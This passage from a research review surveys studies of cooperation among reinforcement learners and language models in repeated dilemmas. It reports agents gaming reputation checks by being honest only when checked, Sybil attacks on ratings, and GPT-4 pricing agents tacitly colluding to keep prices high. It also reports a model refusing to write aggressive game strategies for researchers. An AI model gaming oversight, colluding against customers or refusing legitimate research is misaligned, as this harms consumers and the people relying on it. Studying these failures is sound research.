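The effect of partner choice by itself is harder to determine, because all six conditions included punishment. The closest test comes from the populations that punished at a loss, which could choose partners by reputation and still failed to cooperate, but their failure may have had other causes. The agents made at least 20% of their punishment decisions at random, so they punished by accident about one time in ten, and they lost the full 10 points when they accidentally punished a cooperator. They also trained for only 2,000 episodes, a point at which Anastassacos and colleagues' agents were still in their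 first phase of defection, although the two designs define an episode differently.

Dasgupta and Musolesi also describe a 2021 experiment by Anastassacos and others, in which Q-learners had access to a central reputation scheme. Theory predicted that the scheme could support cooperation, but the learners settled on worse outcomes. This result, like those of the random-matching controls, suggests that learners may fail to reach an equilibrium even when reputation would sustain it once reached.

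In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) gave agents a longer memory of their own past interactions. Each agent sits on a grid and chooses which of its four neighbours to play with, and two neighbours play only if both agree. The agents learned to recognise uncooperative neighbours and to prefer cooperative ones, which produced clusters of cooperators. Agents with longer memories learned more efficiently.

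Two features of the design made this easier. An agent whose partner defected earned the same whether it cooperated or defected. Each agent's reward also depended on both its own points and how well the other move was doing on average across the population.

### How much the experiments establish

The main experiments, by Leung and Turrini and by Russell and colleagues, use random matching as the control. Random matching prevents agents from choosing or leaving a partner, but it also prevents them from playing the same partner repeatedly. The experiments therefore show that agents do better when they can stay together than when they are matched at random, but not whether the freedom to leave helps agents that would otherwise keep the same partner.

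A third group, made up of locked pairs, would answer that. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with students had such a group, and it cooperated more than the students who could leave. For learning agents the evidence is indirect. Anastassacos and colleagues report that two Q-learners with no choice of partner learned to defect every time. Other Q-learners that remember one round have no stable way to cooperate at the haulage payoffs if they keep exploring. Partner choice probably helps agents like these, but nobody has measured how much it helps in the experiments where agents can leave a partner but not choose the next one.

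The training needed also rises steeply as agents know less about each other.

| Experiment | What an agent knows about a new partner | Power over partners | Episodes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | Last move | Choose anyone | 15,000 | Mostly mutual cooperation |
| Leung and Turrini | Last move | Leave | 200,000 | About 85% cooperation |
| Russell and colleagues, two policies | Nothing | Leave | 5 million | About 75% cooperation |
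| Russell and colleagues, three policies | Nothing | Leave | 10 million | About 60% mutual cooperation |

Five million episodes of 20 rounds each are 100 million rounds, so developers would again have to train such agents in simulation. The agents would then learn from the simulated population how to treat strangers. An agent from Russell and colleagues' experiment would start by sending a vague report to every new firm, including those ready to cooperate from the first day.

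These learners are also very simple. Leung and Turrini's agents each learn eight numbers, and the networks in the other experiments have a single layer of up to 256 units between input and output. The small populations may matter less, since Leung and Turrini got nearly the same results with 40 and 60 agents as with 20.

Whether cooperation lasts while agents keep exploring depends on how they explore. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents explored at a fixed rate and still cooperated, but they picked a new partner for every game, so a random pick could affect one game at most. In the experiments where agents can only leave a partner, a random departure ends a partnership that may have taken many rounds to find.

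The agents in Leung and Turrini's study and in Russell and colleagues' study avoid most such accidents because they use the Boltzmann rule. At the studies' settings, an agent takes the worse of two options 27% of the time if it expects that option to earn 1 point less in total, but less than 1% of the time if it expects 5 points less. The agents therefore explore less when a mistake would lose them many points, such as leaving a reliable partner early in an episode. Leung and Turrini warn that cooperative pairs may stay together because of this, and that they might not under the ε-greedy rule.

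The simple model of Out-for-Tat in the last section gives a rough idea of how much random leaving a population could tolerate. In that model, cooperators and defectors can coexist only if a pair of cooperators has at least an 83% chance of surviving each round. If both partners made 10% of their decisions to stay or leave at random, each would leave by accident in 5% of rounds, and the pair would survive about 90% of the time. At 20%, the pair would survive 81% of the time, slightly less than the model requires. Leung and Turrini's agents might tolerate more random leaving because they can see a new partner's last move, but the researchers left that test to future work.

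## How do language models play, and which of their strategies survive selection?

The Q-learners in the last section began with no information about the game, and some needed millions of episodes to learn to cooperate. A language model can play reasonably from the first round because its training text includes a great deal about games, and this one in particular. Some researchers have models choose every move themselves. Others ask a model to write a complete strategy in advance, then simulate a population in which successful players are copied.

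### Choosing moves round by round

Much of this work starts from *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2025), by Elif Akata and colleagues. They found that GPT-4 played much like Grim Trigger: it cooperated with cooperative partners, but after a partner defected once, it defected for the rest of the game.

In *Nicer than Humans* (2024), Nicoló Fontana, Francesco Pierri and Luca Maria Aiello had three models play 100 rounds against opponents that moved at random, some defecting more often than others. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave occasional defections more readily than people usually do, while Llama 3 mostly defected unless its opponent always cooperated. A random opponent doesn't respond to rewards or punishments, so this experiment shows how a model reacts to its opponent, but not whether it can get an opponent to cooperate.

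In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, against opponents that do respond to the models' moves. The opponents were two extortionate and two generous strategies from Hilbe and colleagues' experiment with students, including an extortioner that demands the three-to-one split described earlier. Each model played 50 games against each opponent. The prompt gave the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, set the length at exactly 30 rounds and asked the model to maximise its total score.

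Three of the five were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The other two had only the usual training to follow instructions. The table shows how much more often each model cooperated with the generous opponents than with the extortionate ones, in percentage points.

| Player | Type | Difference in cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +53 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +33 |
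| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | +7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −12 |
| Hilbe and colleagues' students | People | +34 |

Jung and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as passively compliant, because they kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. But their measure is based on how closely a model behaves like a person, not on how many points it scores. Against the three-to-one extortioner, a player that cooperates in all 30 rounds can expect about 55 points, while one that always defects gets 30.

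The reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection with the extortioners. In reasoning published by Jung and colleagues, Qwen estimated the chance p that its opponent would cooperate, compared an expected payoff of 3p for cooperating with 4p + 1 for defecting, and chose to defect. A learner without memory faces the same comparison, which leaves out any effect of the current move on the opponent's later moves.

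Jung and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt warning that the best move for a single round might not give the highest total. Qwen's difference then rose from 53 to 80 points. It cooperated steadily with generous opponents and still stopped cooperating with extortioners. The same sentence had almost no effect on Llama. Qwen could evidently reciprocate but didn't always do so without the warning, although this comparison covers only one model of each type.

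The models also responded to reputation. In one-round games with strangers, the reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with opponents that had a good public score than with those that had a bad one. The difference was 37 points for the instruction-tuned models. Telling the models that future opponents would see their move raised cooperation by 12 points for the reasoning models and 4 points for the instruction-tuned models.

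### The same game in different units

In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not change how agents play, because the thresholds for δ are ratios of payoff differences, and scaling leaves those ratios unchanged. The haulage agents should play the same way whether their firms count in points or in hundredths of a point.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested five commercial models. Each model played a copy of itself for ten rounds and was told the length in advance. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, with penalties to minimise. A player received a penalty of 0 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran the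 game in five languages, playing 10,000 games in total.

The table shows how often each model cooperated at the scale where it cooperated least and at the scale where it cooperated most.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The largest changes were at the smallest scales, where some or all of the penalties were fractions. Grok mostly defected at those scales and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. The models didn't all change in the same direction, so their average varied by only 15 points and hid most of the effect.

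Each player's prompt also said that it was either cooperative or selfish, so these rates don't show how the models play without such an instruction. Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the "selfish" instruction at every scale. For Qwen, the difference was smaller at the larger scales but still 68 points. Han and colleagues don't know why. One possible explanation is the interrogation story, in which "cooperative" could describe a suspect who helps the police.

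The effect of scale also depended on the language of the prompt. The wording may partly explain this, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told the players to maximise a reward.

In most games, the models' moves didn't exactly match Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit for Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. A model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, which is a poor basis for reciprocity. Two models with the same cooperation rate can therefore respond very differently to a defector. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes a similar gap in networks of players, where models can resemble people as a group but not individually.

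### Selection among written strategies

Caoyun Fan and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models could misread a record of moves, missing patterns as simple as an opponent copying them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, therefore asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies in words, which ChatGPT-4o translated into Python programs. This method lets people read and test a program before they use it.

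Each model wrote 25 strategies under an aggressive instruction, 25 under a cooperative one and 25 under a neutral one. It did this with three kinds of prompt:

- A direct prompt described the game in the language of game theory.
- A self-criticism prompt had the model criticise and rewrite its answer to the direct prompt.
- A disguised prompt presented a situation such as a trade negotiation and asked for a plan. Only then did it explain the game and ask the model to adapt the plan to it.

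Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with the payoffs used here. The researchers then ran a Moran process with 12 players, each with one of the three instructions. Before every match, a player drew one of the 25 strategies for its instruction at random. The process ended when all 12 had the same instruction.

Willis and colleagues ran each setting 100 times starting with four players for each of the three instructions, and 100 times starting with eight aggressive players and two players for each of the other instructions. If the instructions made no difference, aggressive players would win a third of the runs from the equal start and two thirds of the runs from the mostly aggressive start.

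The cooperative and neutral strategies were hard to tell apart because both usually began by cooperating and then played something close to Tit for Tat. Aggressive strategies won only 4% to 19% of the runs with a balanced start, depending on the model and the prompt.

Aggressive players did better when they were already in the majority. With ChatGPT-4o and the direct prompt, they won 66% of those runs, almost exactly what would be expected by chance.

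| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 | 2.26 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 | 2.99 |

At the start, an aggressive player meets seven other aggressive players, two cooperative ones and two neutral ones, and averages (7 × 1.81 + 2 × 2.09 + 2 × 2.26)/11 = 1.94 points. A cooperative player meets eight aggressive players, one cooperative one and two neutral ones, and averages (8 × 1.55 + 3.00 + 2 × 2.99)/11, which is also 1.94, so selection favours neither. It would favour cooperation if there were a few more cooperators, and aggression if there were a few fewer.

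The researchers assigned the attitudes in this design, so it doesn't test what a model would choose. The neutral instruction comes closest to letting a model choose, and the strategies models wrote under it cooperated. Willis and colleagues suggest that training models to match human values may have inclined them to cooperate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academic scientists sharing their findings, so the researchers had to change the scenario to commercial engineering.

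The design may also understate how well aggression can do. Players draw a new strategy for every match, so the best of the 25 aggressive strategies can't spread through selection.

### Newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, running each setting 500 times. From the balanced start without noise, the cooperative instruction won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral instruction in the other two. GPT-5.4 Mini with the self-criticism prompt had the highest share of cooperative wins, at 70%. Aggression won an average of 13% of runs across the 12 combinations.

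In every combination without noise, aggressive strategies also won less often than chance would predict when they started with a majority. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the direct prompt, they won only 12% of those runs. Claude's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other, so aggressive players averaged about 1.3 points at the start, compared with 2.2 for cooperative ones.

The results were worse when each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. With this noise and an aggressive majority at the start, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the disguised prompt ended aggressive in 77% of runs, the highest figure in the study but only ten points above the 67% expected by chance. The average across all 12 combinations was about 65%.

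Noise seems to have removed most of the advantage of cooperative strategies while giving aggressive ones little benefit. After a mistake, strategies close to Tit for Tat keep retaliating against each other, as shown earlier, so cooperative players earn less from each other. Willis and colleagues add that noise can hide aggression, because a defection might be an accident.

*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) then tested four Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. GPT-5.4 Mini translated all their strategies into code. In the earlier extension, each provider's own model had done this, so a difference between two models could have come from how they coded their strategies rather than from the strategies themselves.

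From the balanced start without noise, cooperative strategies won most often in 6 of the 12 combinations and neutral strategies in the other 6. When DeepSeek V4 translated a random tenth of the strategies instead, the number of combinations where cooperative strategies won most often rose to 9. Cooperative and neutral results were often so close that a small change could reverse their order. The result of 10 out of 12 for the other models calls for the same caution, especially since cooperative and neutral strategies behave so similarly.

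Aggression is easier to measure. With the direct prompt and a balanced start, aggressive strategies won from 1% of runs (Qwen3-Max) to 9% (DeepSeek V4 Pro), and using the second translator changed these figures by at most four percentage points. The average was 5%, the same as for the four models in the earlier study. Results differed more between individual developers than between the Chinese and Western groups.

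### Do the models recognise the game?

A model that has learned from its training text that Tit for Tat does well could cooperate in a test but behave differently in a real dispute with similar payoffs. Willis and colleagues wrote their disguised prompt partly to get the models to reason differently. Judging by the strategies, the models still seemed to recognise the game's structure and apply what they knew about game theory, but the researchers didn't measure this.

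The results for the eight newer models roughly indicate whether the disguise mattered. The table shows how often aggression won without noise, averaged over the eight models.

| Prompt | Balanced start | Aggressive majority |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5% | 27% |
| Disguised | 16% | 52% |
| Self-criticism | 17% | 48% |
| Expected by chance | 33% | 67% |

Aggression won more often with the disguised prompt than with the direct prompt for all eight models, from both starts. The self-criticism prompt, which describes the game openly, had almost the same effect, so the result for the disguised prompt does not establish that models cooperate mainly when they recognise the textbook game.

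Both of these prompts have the model work on its strategy more than once, and this may matter more than the disguise. Under the direct prompt, an aggressive strategy is often close to Always Defect, which does badly against reciprocators. A second attempt tends to make aggressive strategies more cooperative, so they score better. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies earned 1.00 point a round against its cooperative ones with the direct prompt, and 2.42 after self-criticism.

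The studies of direct play also suggest that models do more than recall a rule. Han and colleagues' prompt called the moves "Option A" and "Option B" but kept the interrogation story, which is probably the best-known description of the game. A model that recognised the story and applied a remembered strategy should have played the same way at every payoff scale, but none of the five models did. In Jung and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B used the payoffs to decide when to defect, though it calculated as if the game had only one round.

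A better test, which none of these studies tried, would disguise the game and also change the payoffs so that the textbook strategy does badly. If T were 7, for example, two players would earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. A model that still recommended steady cooperation would probably be relying on memory.

### Tournaments and the donor game

Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) ran evolutionary tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played directly. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round and collected 32,000 written explanations of the models' choices. According to Zúñiga Bolívar's summary, Google's Gemini models were aggressive and OpenAI's models were cooperative, as in the Moran experiments.

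A model's developer is still a poor predictor of how it will play. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated in at least 68% of moves at every payoff scale in Han and colleagues' study. The aggressive strategies that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from the direct prompt cooperated with each other in 41% of moves, compared with 8% for those from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) studied selection in the donor game, in which one player gives up some of its resources so that another receives a larger amount. If two players can each give up 1 point to give the other 2, their choices form a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. In Vallinder and Hughes's version, however, cooperation depends on indirect reciprocity. The recipient of a donation isn't expected to repay it, so giving benefits the donor only if other players later reward a reputation for generosity.

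In a comparison of populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, Claude cooperated the most and GPT-4o the least. Zúñiga Bolívar contrasts GPT-4o's result with GPT-5.4 Mini's high cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and suggests that a model's generation matters as well as its developer. The difference between the games could also explain the contrast. Rewarding a partner for its last move takes less judgement than deciding which strangers deserve help, so a model may do well in one game and badly in the other.

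### Why selection favoured selfishness in large groups

A later study, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reached a much less encouraging result. It simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. The assistants' strategies came from either a "collective" instruction to put the group first or a "selfish" one. The assistants played three group dilemmas in groups of 4 or 64, for 20 rounds at a time.

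In one of these, the public goods game, each player either keeps 1 point or contributes it to a fund that doubles the contributions and shares them equally. After the games, each user compared results with another user and might copy that user's model and instruction. The table shows the outcome of this game after 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0%, the lowest possible total, to 100%, the highest.

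| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the collective instruction | 40% | 11% |
| Welfare | 65% | 4% |

The selfish instruction also dominated the groups of 64 in the other two games, and welfare there was 23% and 15%.

The version of this study that Willis and colleagues presented at a workshop in May 2026 compares three recent models with each other and includes no older ones, so it doesn't support Zúñiga Bolívar's description of the study as finding that newer models make outcomes worse. Even without that finding, its results point in a different direction from the cooperative results of the two-player game, and the studies differ in their selection rule, population size, game and models.

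In the Moran process, a player's chance of being copied is proportional to its score. In the later study, a user copies another with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the other user's lead in score on a scale from 0 to 1. Users with equal scores copy each other half the time, and the largest possible lead raises this to only 73%. Willis and colleagues found that their results depended on how strongly users responded to leads, but larger groups did worse at every strength they tried.

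Chance affects selection more in small populations. If aggression always had 90% of the fitness of the alternatives and started with a third of the population, it would still win a Moran process with 12 players about 21% of the time. With 512 players, it would practically never win. Many of the results from 12 players are therefore close to chance even where one instruction has a real advantage. A larger population makes whichever instruction has the advantage more likely to win, but doesn't by itself favour selfishness.

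The selection rule and the population of 512 were the same for groups of 4 and groups of 64, so neither can explain why welfare was so much lower in the groups of 64. That leaves the game itself as the explanation. A player who contributes 1 point gets half a point back from the fund in a group of 4 but only about 0.03 in a group of 64, so it loses almost twice as much by contributing in the larger group.

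Retaliation is also harder to target in a large group. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they couldn't tell who had defected, as a reciprocator always can in the two-player game. A player that stopped contributing in response would hurt the cooperators as much as the defectors. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the higher cost of contributing.

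Differences between the models are unlikely to be the main reason, because GPT-5.4 Mini appears in both sets of experiments. In the two-player game with the direct prompt, its aggressive strategies defected almost all the time. Its cooperative strategies defected in return, so the aggressive ones earned about 1.1 points a round against them, while the cooperative ones earned 3 with each other. In the public goods game, GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies also defected in most situations. In groups of 4, only 9% of users ended up with the selfish strategies, compared with 65% in groups of 64.

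## What goes wrong when cooperation is rewarded through a proxy?

In the experiments described so far, researchers could count every cooperative move. A firm that wants its agent to cooperate usually can't do this, so it rewards something easier to measure. It might use the agent's reputation, the share of moves that count as cooperative, or the amount the agent and its partner earn together. Under Goodhart's law, each of these measures should become less informative once agents learn to pursue it. Some of the resulting failures have appeared in experiments, while others have been predicted only by calculation or argument.

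### A good record and a reliable partner

Suppose an industry body checks haulage agents' reports on a fraction v of days and publishes the results. Firms change partners every day, so the published record is all they know about each other. An agent that knows which days the body checks can report accurately on those days and vaguely on the others. Against an honest partner, it averages 3v + 5(1 − v) points a day and its partner averages 3v. The table shows each agent's daily average at v = 0.5.

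| | Partner is always accurate | Partner is accurate only when checked |
|---|---|---|
| Always accurate | 3 | 1.5 |
| Accurate only when checked | 4 | 2 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. An agent earns more by cheating on unchecked days, whatever its partner does, but if every agent cheats, each earns 2 points a day instead of 3. Every agent's record stays perfect, so firms can't use the records to avoid agents that cheat. Checking more days reduces the gain from cheating but doesn't remove it. At v = 0.9, an agent that cheats still earns 3.2 points a day from an honest partner.

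Random checks work much better. Suppose agents can't predict the checks, and once an agent fails one, every future partner sends it vague reports. At δ = 0.9, a vague report gains the agent 2 points today but loses it future cooperation worth 18 points if the body catches it. The agent therefore no longer gains by cheating once the body checks it on at least one day in nine, which takes far fewer checks than the announced ones that failed above.

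Two firms together earn 4 points a day more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. If the body checks each firm's agent every nine days on average, the checks use up this whole gain once each one costs 18 points. If one check in twenty marks an accurate report as vague, an honest agent's expected total falls from 30 points to about 29. A milder penalty would make such mistakes less harmful but require more checks. If a caught agent lost only one day of cooperation, the body would have to check about three days in four.

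Longer records help against an agent that cooperates once to attract partners and then exploits them, but not against agents that cheat only on unchecked days, because that cheating never enters the record. But a long record is slow to change. An agent with 100 accurate reports would have to send 12 vague ones before its average dropped below 90%, whereas two would be enough if the record covered only its last ten reports. A good record can also attract exploiters, as it did in the second phase of Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment.

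Agents may also be able to falsify the record. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, mentions false reviews, attempts to discourage reviews from dissatisfied customers, and Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many. An agent with good ratings from 10 of its 20 partners would need 80 false ones to reach 90%. If it can create identities without limit, it can invent 80 partners to supply them.

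Free identities also let an agent abandon a bad record. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's 2001 article "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players could start again under a new name. They showed that players can't achieve substantially more cooperation than they get by distrusting every newcomer, even an honest one, until it has earned a good record.

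Friedman and Resnick considered two remedies, an entry fee and a single identity that its owner can't replace. In the haulage example, a fee of 2.22 points per identity is enough to deter cheating, because paying it again the next day cancels the 2 points gained. An honest agent pays once and keeps 27.8 of its 30 points, compared with 26.2 after two rounds of hazing. An agent that invented 80 partners would pay about 178 points in fees. But a fee can exclude newcomers who can't afford it, and irreplaceable identities require someone to verify who owns each agent.

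Friedman and Resnick prove their result for a model, and Manheim supports his claims about ratings with examples. Agents in the partner-choice experiments described earlier couldn't falsify their records, so those experiments don't show whether learning agents would discover these tricks or how much cooperation would survive them.

### More cooperation, less welfare

Even an accurate count of cooperative moves can be a misleading proxy, because people usually want cooperation for its benefits. If one haulage agent already reports accurately, an accurate report from the other adds only 1 point to the firms' total payoff. An incentive scheme that uses up more than 1 point to obtain that second report raises the cooperation rate from 50% to 100% but lowers welfare, which is the total payoff minus what the scheme uses up.

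In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) simulated this conflict in populations of 50 players. The players met in one-round prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and tended to copy those with higher scores. In one set of simulations, some cooperators gave up 1 point to punish a partner who had defected. In another, they gave up 1 point to reward a partner who had cooperated.

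Punishment produced more cooperation in most cases, but reward produced more welfare. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point to raise or lower its partner's payoff by 3. A cooperator and a defector earn a total of 1 point without incentives, but −3 if the cooperator punishes the defector. Two cooperators earn a total of 6 points if they reward each other, instead of 2. When incentives changed the partner's payoff by more for the same sacrifice, welfare generally rose under reward and fell under punishment.

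The advantage of reward depends partly on the assumption that a reward is worth more to the recipient than to the giver. If each player gives up 1 point to give the other 3, both gain 2 points, even without the prisoner's dilemma. They wouldn't gain this way if the reward were worth no more to the recipient than to the giver.

Han, Duong and Perc also modelled an outside institution that pays for the incentives. In one case, a cooperator received only 0.7 points for each point the institution spent. Each cooperator gives up 1 point to provide others with 2, which adds 1 point to the population's total. The table shows how much of that point remains after the losses from paying the reward.

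| Reward received | Institution spends | Net gain per cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.71 | 0.49 |
| 2.0 | 2.86 | 0.14 |
| 2.5 | 3.57 | −0.07 |

In the simulations, welfare was highest at a reward of about 1.2 points, where only about half of the players cooperated. A larger reward would have brought more cooperation but less welfare. With a punishment that took 3 points from a defector for each point spent, welfare peaked when about 80% cooperated.

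In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) proved part of this for games in which defecting has the same advantage however many others cooperate, which isn't true of the haulage payoffs. In these games, the reward that maximises welfare is either zero or close to the amount that just cancels the advantage of defecting. The nonzero reward gets closer to that amount as players respond more strongly to differences in score. An institution that must guarantee a certain cooperation rate may have to pay more than this and accept lower welfare.

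Nguyen and colleagues also found that reward usually produced more welfare than punishment. But they counted welfare only over periods when the population contained both cooperators and defectors. When everyone cooperates, an institution that uses rewards still has to pay every player, while one that uses punishment has nobody to punish. Leaving out periods of full cooperation probably makes reward look better than it is.

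Language models can also keep cooperating when it has no benefit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five commercial models in a six-player game. Each player began with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, an equal share of which was 20 per player, all the players lost their remaining savings with a stated probability.

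| Risk of losing everything | Average kept if nobody contributes | Kept if everyone contributes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 20 |
| 30% | 28 | 20 |
| 50% | 20 | 20 |
| 90% | 4 | 20 |

Below a risk of 50%, the group does best if nobody contributes. Yet when each model played with copies of itself, four of the five contributed roughly an equal share at every positive risk level, and four contributed even when the risk was zero. Anyone who scored these models by their contributions would have rated them just as highly when they gave away half their wealth for no benefit.

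The prompt may have encouraged this, because it said the group "must" reach the target and never stated a player's own goal. At zero risk, neutral wording didn't reduce contributions, but most models contributed less when the prompt explicitly stated that only the player's own payoff mattered. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff at each risk level, so they weren't contributing simply because they misunderstood the payoffs.

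Ranking agents by their earnings within a group has the opposite problem. Unless a failed group is certain to lose everything, a player that contributes less than another in the same group can expect to earn more, whether or not the group succeeds. When Huynh and colleagues simulated selection, the winner depended on the population, as in the tournaments. In a population of only six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups succeeded less often. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, selection at moderate and high risk favoured a model that contributed exactly its share.

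### When cooperation harms outsiders

Agents that maximise their joint payoff can still harm people who aren't players. Suppose the two haulage agents set delivery prices instead of exchanging reports. Cooperating now means keeping prices high, and defecting means undercutting the other firm. The payoff table includes both firms' profits but not the cost to their customers.

Firms collude tacitly when they keep prices high without an agreement, because each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether Q-learners would do this. Two simulated firms sold similar products that cost 1 unit each to make. In every period, each firm's Q-learner chose one of 15 prices after seeing both firms' prices from the previous period. Neither learner had instructions to collude or any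 way to communicate, and both explored less over time.

At the one-round equilibrium, both firms would charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. Under the experiment's demand function, moving from the lower price to the higher one raises the firms' combined profit by 0.23 per potential customer and costs customers 0.39. Customers lose more than the firms gain because some stop buying.

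The learners' prices were almost always above the one-round equilibrium, though rarely as high as the monopoly price. Their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the equilibrium level to the monopoly level, depending on the learning and exploration rates. If one firm cut its price, the other retaliated for a limited time, then both gradually returned to high prices. With three or four firms, the learners still colluded substantially, though less than with two.

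Two more tests suggest that much of this was real reciprocity. When Calvano and colleagues removed the learners' memory, so that they couldn't retaliate, prices fell close to the one-round equilibrium. Profits also fell steeply when the learners gave the future little weight. With the settings studied most closely, about half the runs ended with each learner playing a best reply to the other, and in the rest the learners were usually close to it.

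Critics reply that the high prices depend on how the learners are set up. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes simulations in which Q-learners colluded because they updated one entry at a time, and a proof that updating all the entries at once prevents collusion. As noted earlier, such updating also reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites evidence that Q-learners don't collude if they explore enough, and says there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

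High prices can also arise without any threat of retaliation. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites work from 2023 that calls collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain it and "spurious" if the algorithms just have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. In the 2025 paper's model, Q-learners can get stuck at high prices when they stop experimenting. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds high prices with a simpler method, in which a firm estimates demand and then chooses the price that looks best.

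Customers pay too much whether the algorithms have overlooked a profitable price cut or retaliation sustains the high prices, but the remedy differs. In the first case, a firm that improves its algorithm will undercut its competitor, and prices should fall. In the second, a better algorithm may keep prices high more reliably. Calvano and colleagues' results look mostly like the second kind, but at typical settings their learners needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would be impractical for most firms in a real market.

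Language models reach high prices much faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in nearly the same simulated market for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention that the competitor was a computer program. The agents couldn't communicate.

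Fish and colleagues compared two prompts in 21 runs each. One repeatedly told the agent not to undermine profitability. The other encouraged more exploration and said that a firm usually sells more by undercutting its competitor. Both prompts led to prices above the one-round equilibrium. With the first prompt, profits came close to the monopoly level and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. Neither prompt suggested collusion, so a regulator who read them would have found nothing obviously wrong.

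The agents sometimes wrote warnings against starting a price war in their plans. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's plan with one of them. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to price cuts with price cuts over several periods, which is consistent with using retaliation to keep prices up.

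Objections about how Q-learners update their tables don't apply here, because the models' weights stayed fixed. The newer GPT-5.2 also set high prices. But the results differed between the two prompts, so they depend on the set-up too, and a firm might instruct its pricing agent quite differently.

### Do several optimisers make Goodhart's law worse?

Manheim argues that Goodhart effects become more complex and harder to prevent when several agents optimise at once. Every agent relies on a simplified model of its surroundings, and other agents are especially hard to model. Together, agents can push a system into conditions where a measure no longer tracks the goal it stands for, even if none of them could do so alone. His example is two simple pricing programs on Amazon that kept reacting to each other until they priced an ordinary biology book at tens of millions of dollars.

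Manheim distinguishes five kinds of failure. Agents may steer a system to an outcome that at least one of them did not expect, or get in each other's way even though their goals are compatible. An agent may also exploit weaknesses in another's model, feed it false or selected evidence, or tamper with its reward or outputs. He illustrates most of these with toy models and examples, but doesn't measure how much worse the effects become as the number of agents grows.

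The reputation example supports his argument. An agent that is vague only on unchecked days gives its partners selected evidence, and the damage grows faster than the number of agents that do this. If a share g of agents cheat and the body checks half of all days, the average payoff falls by (g + g²)/2 points a day. When cheats are rare, each one lowers the population's total payoff by about half a point a day. When every agent cheats, the loss per agent is a full point instead of half a point, because cheats also meet each other and both defect.

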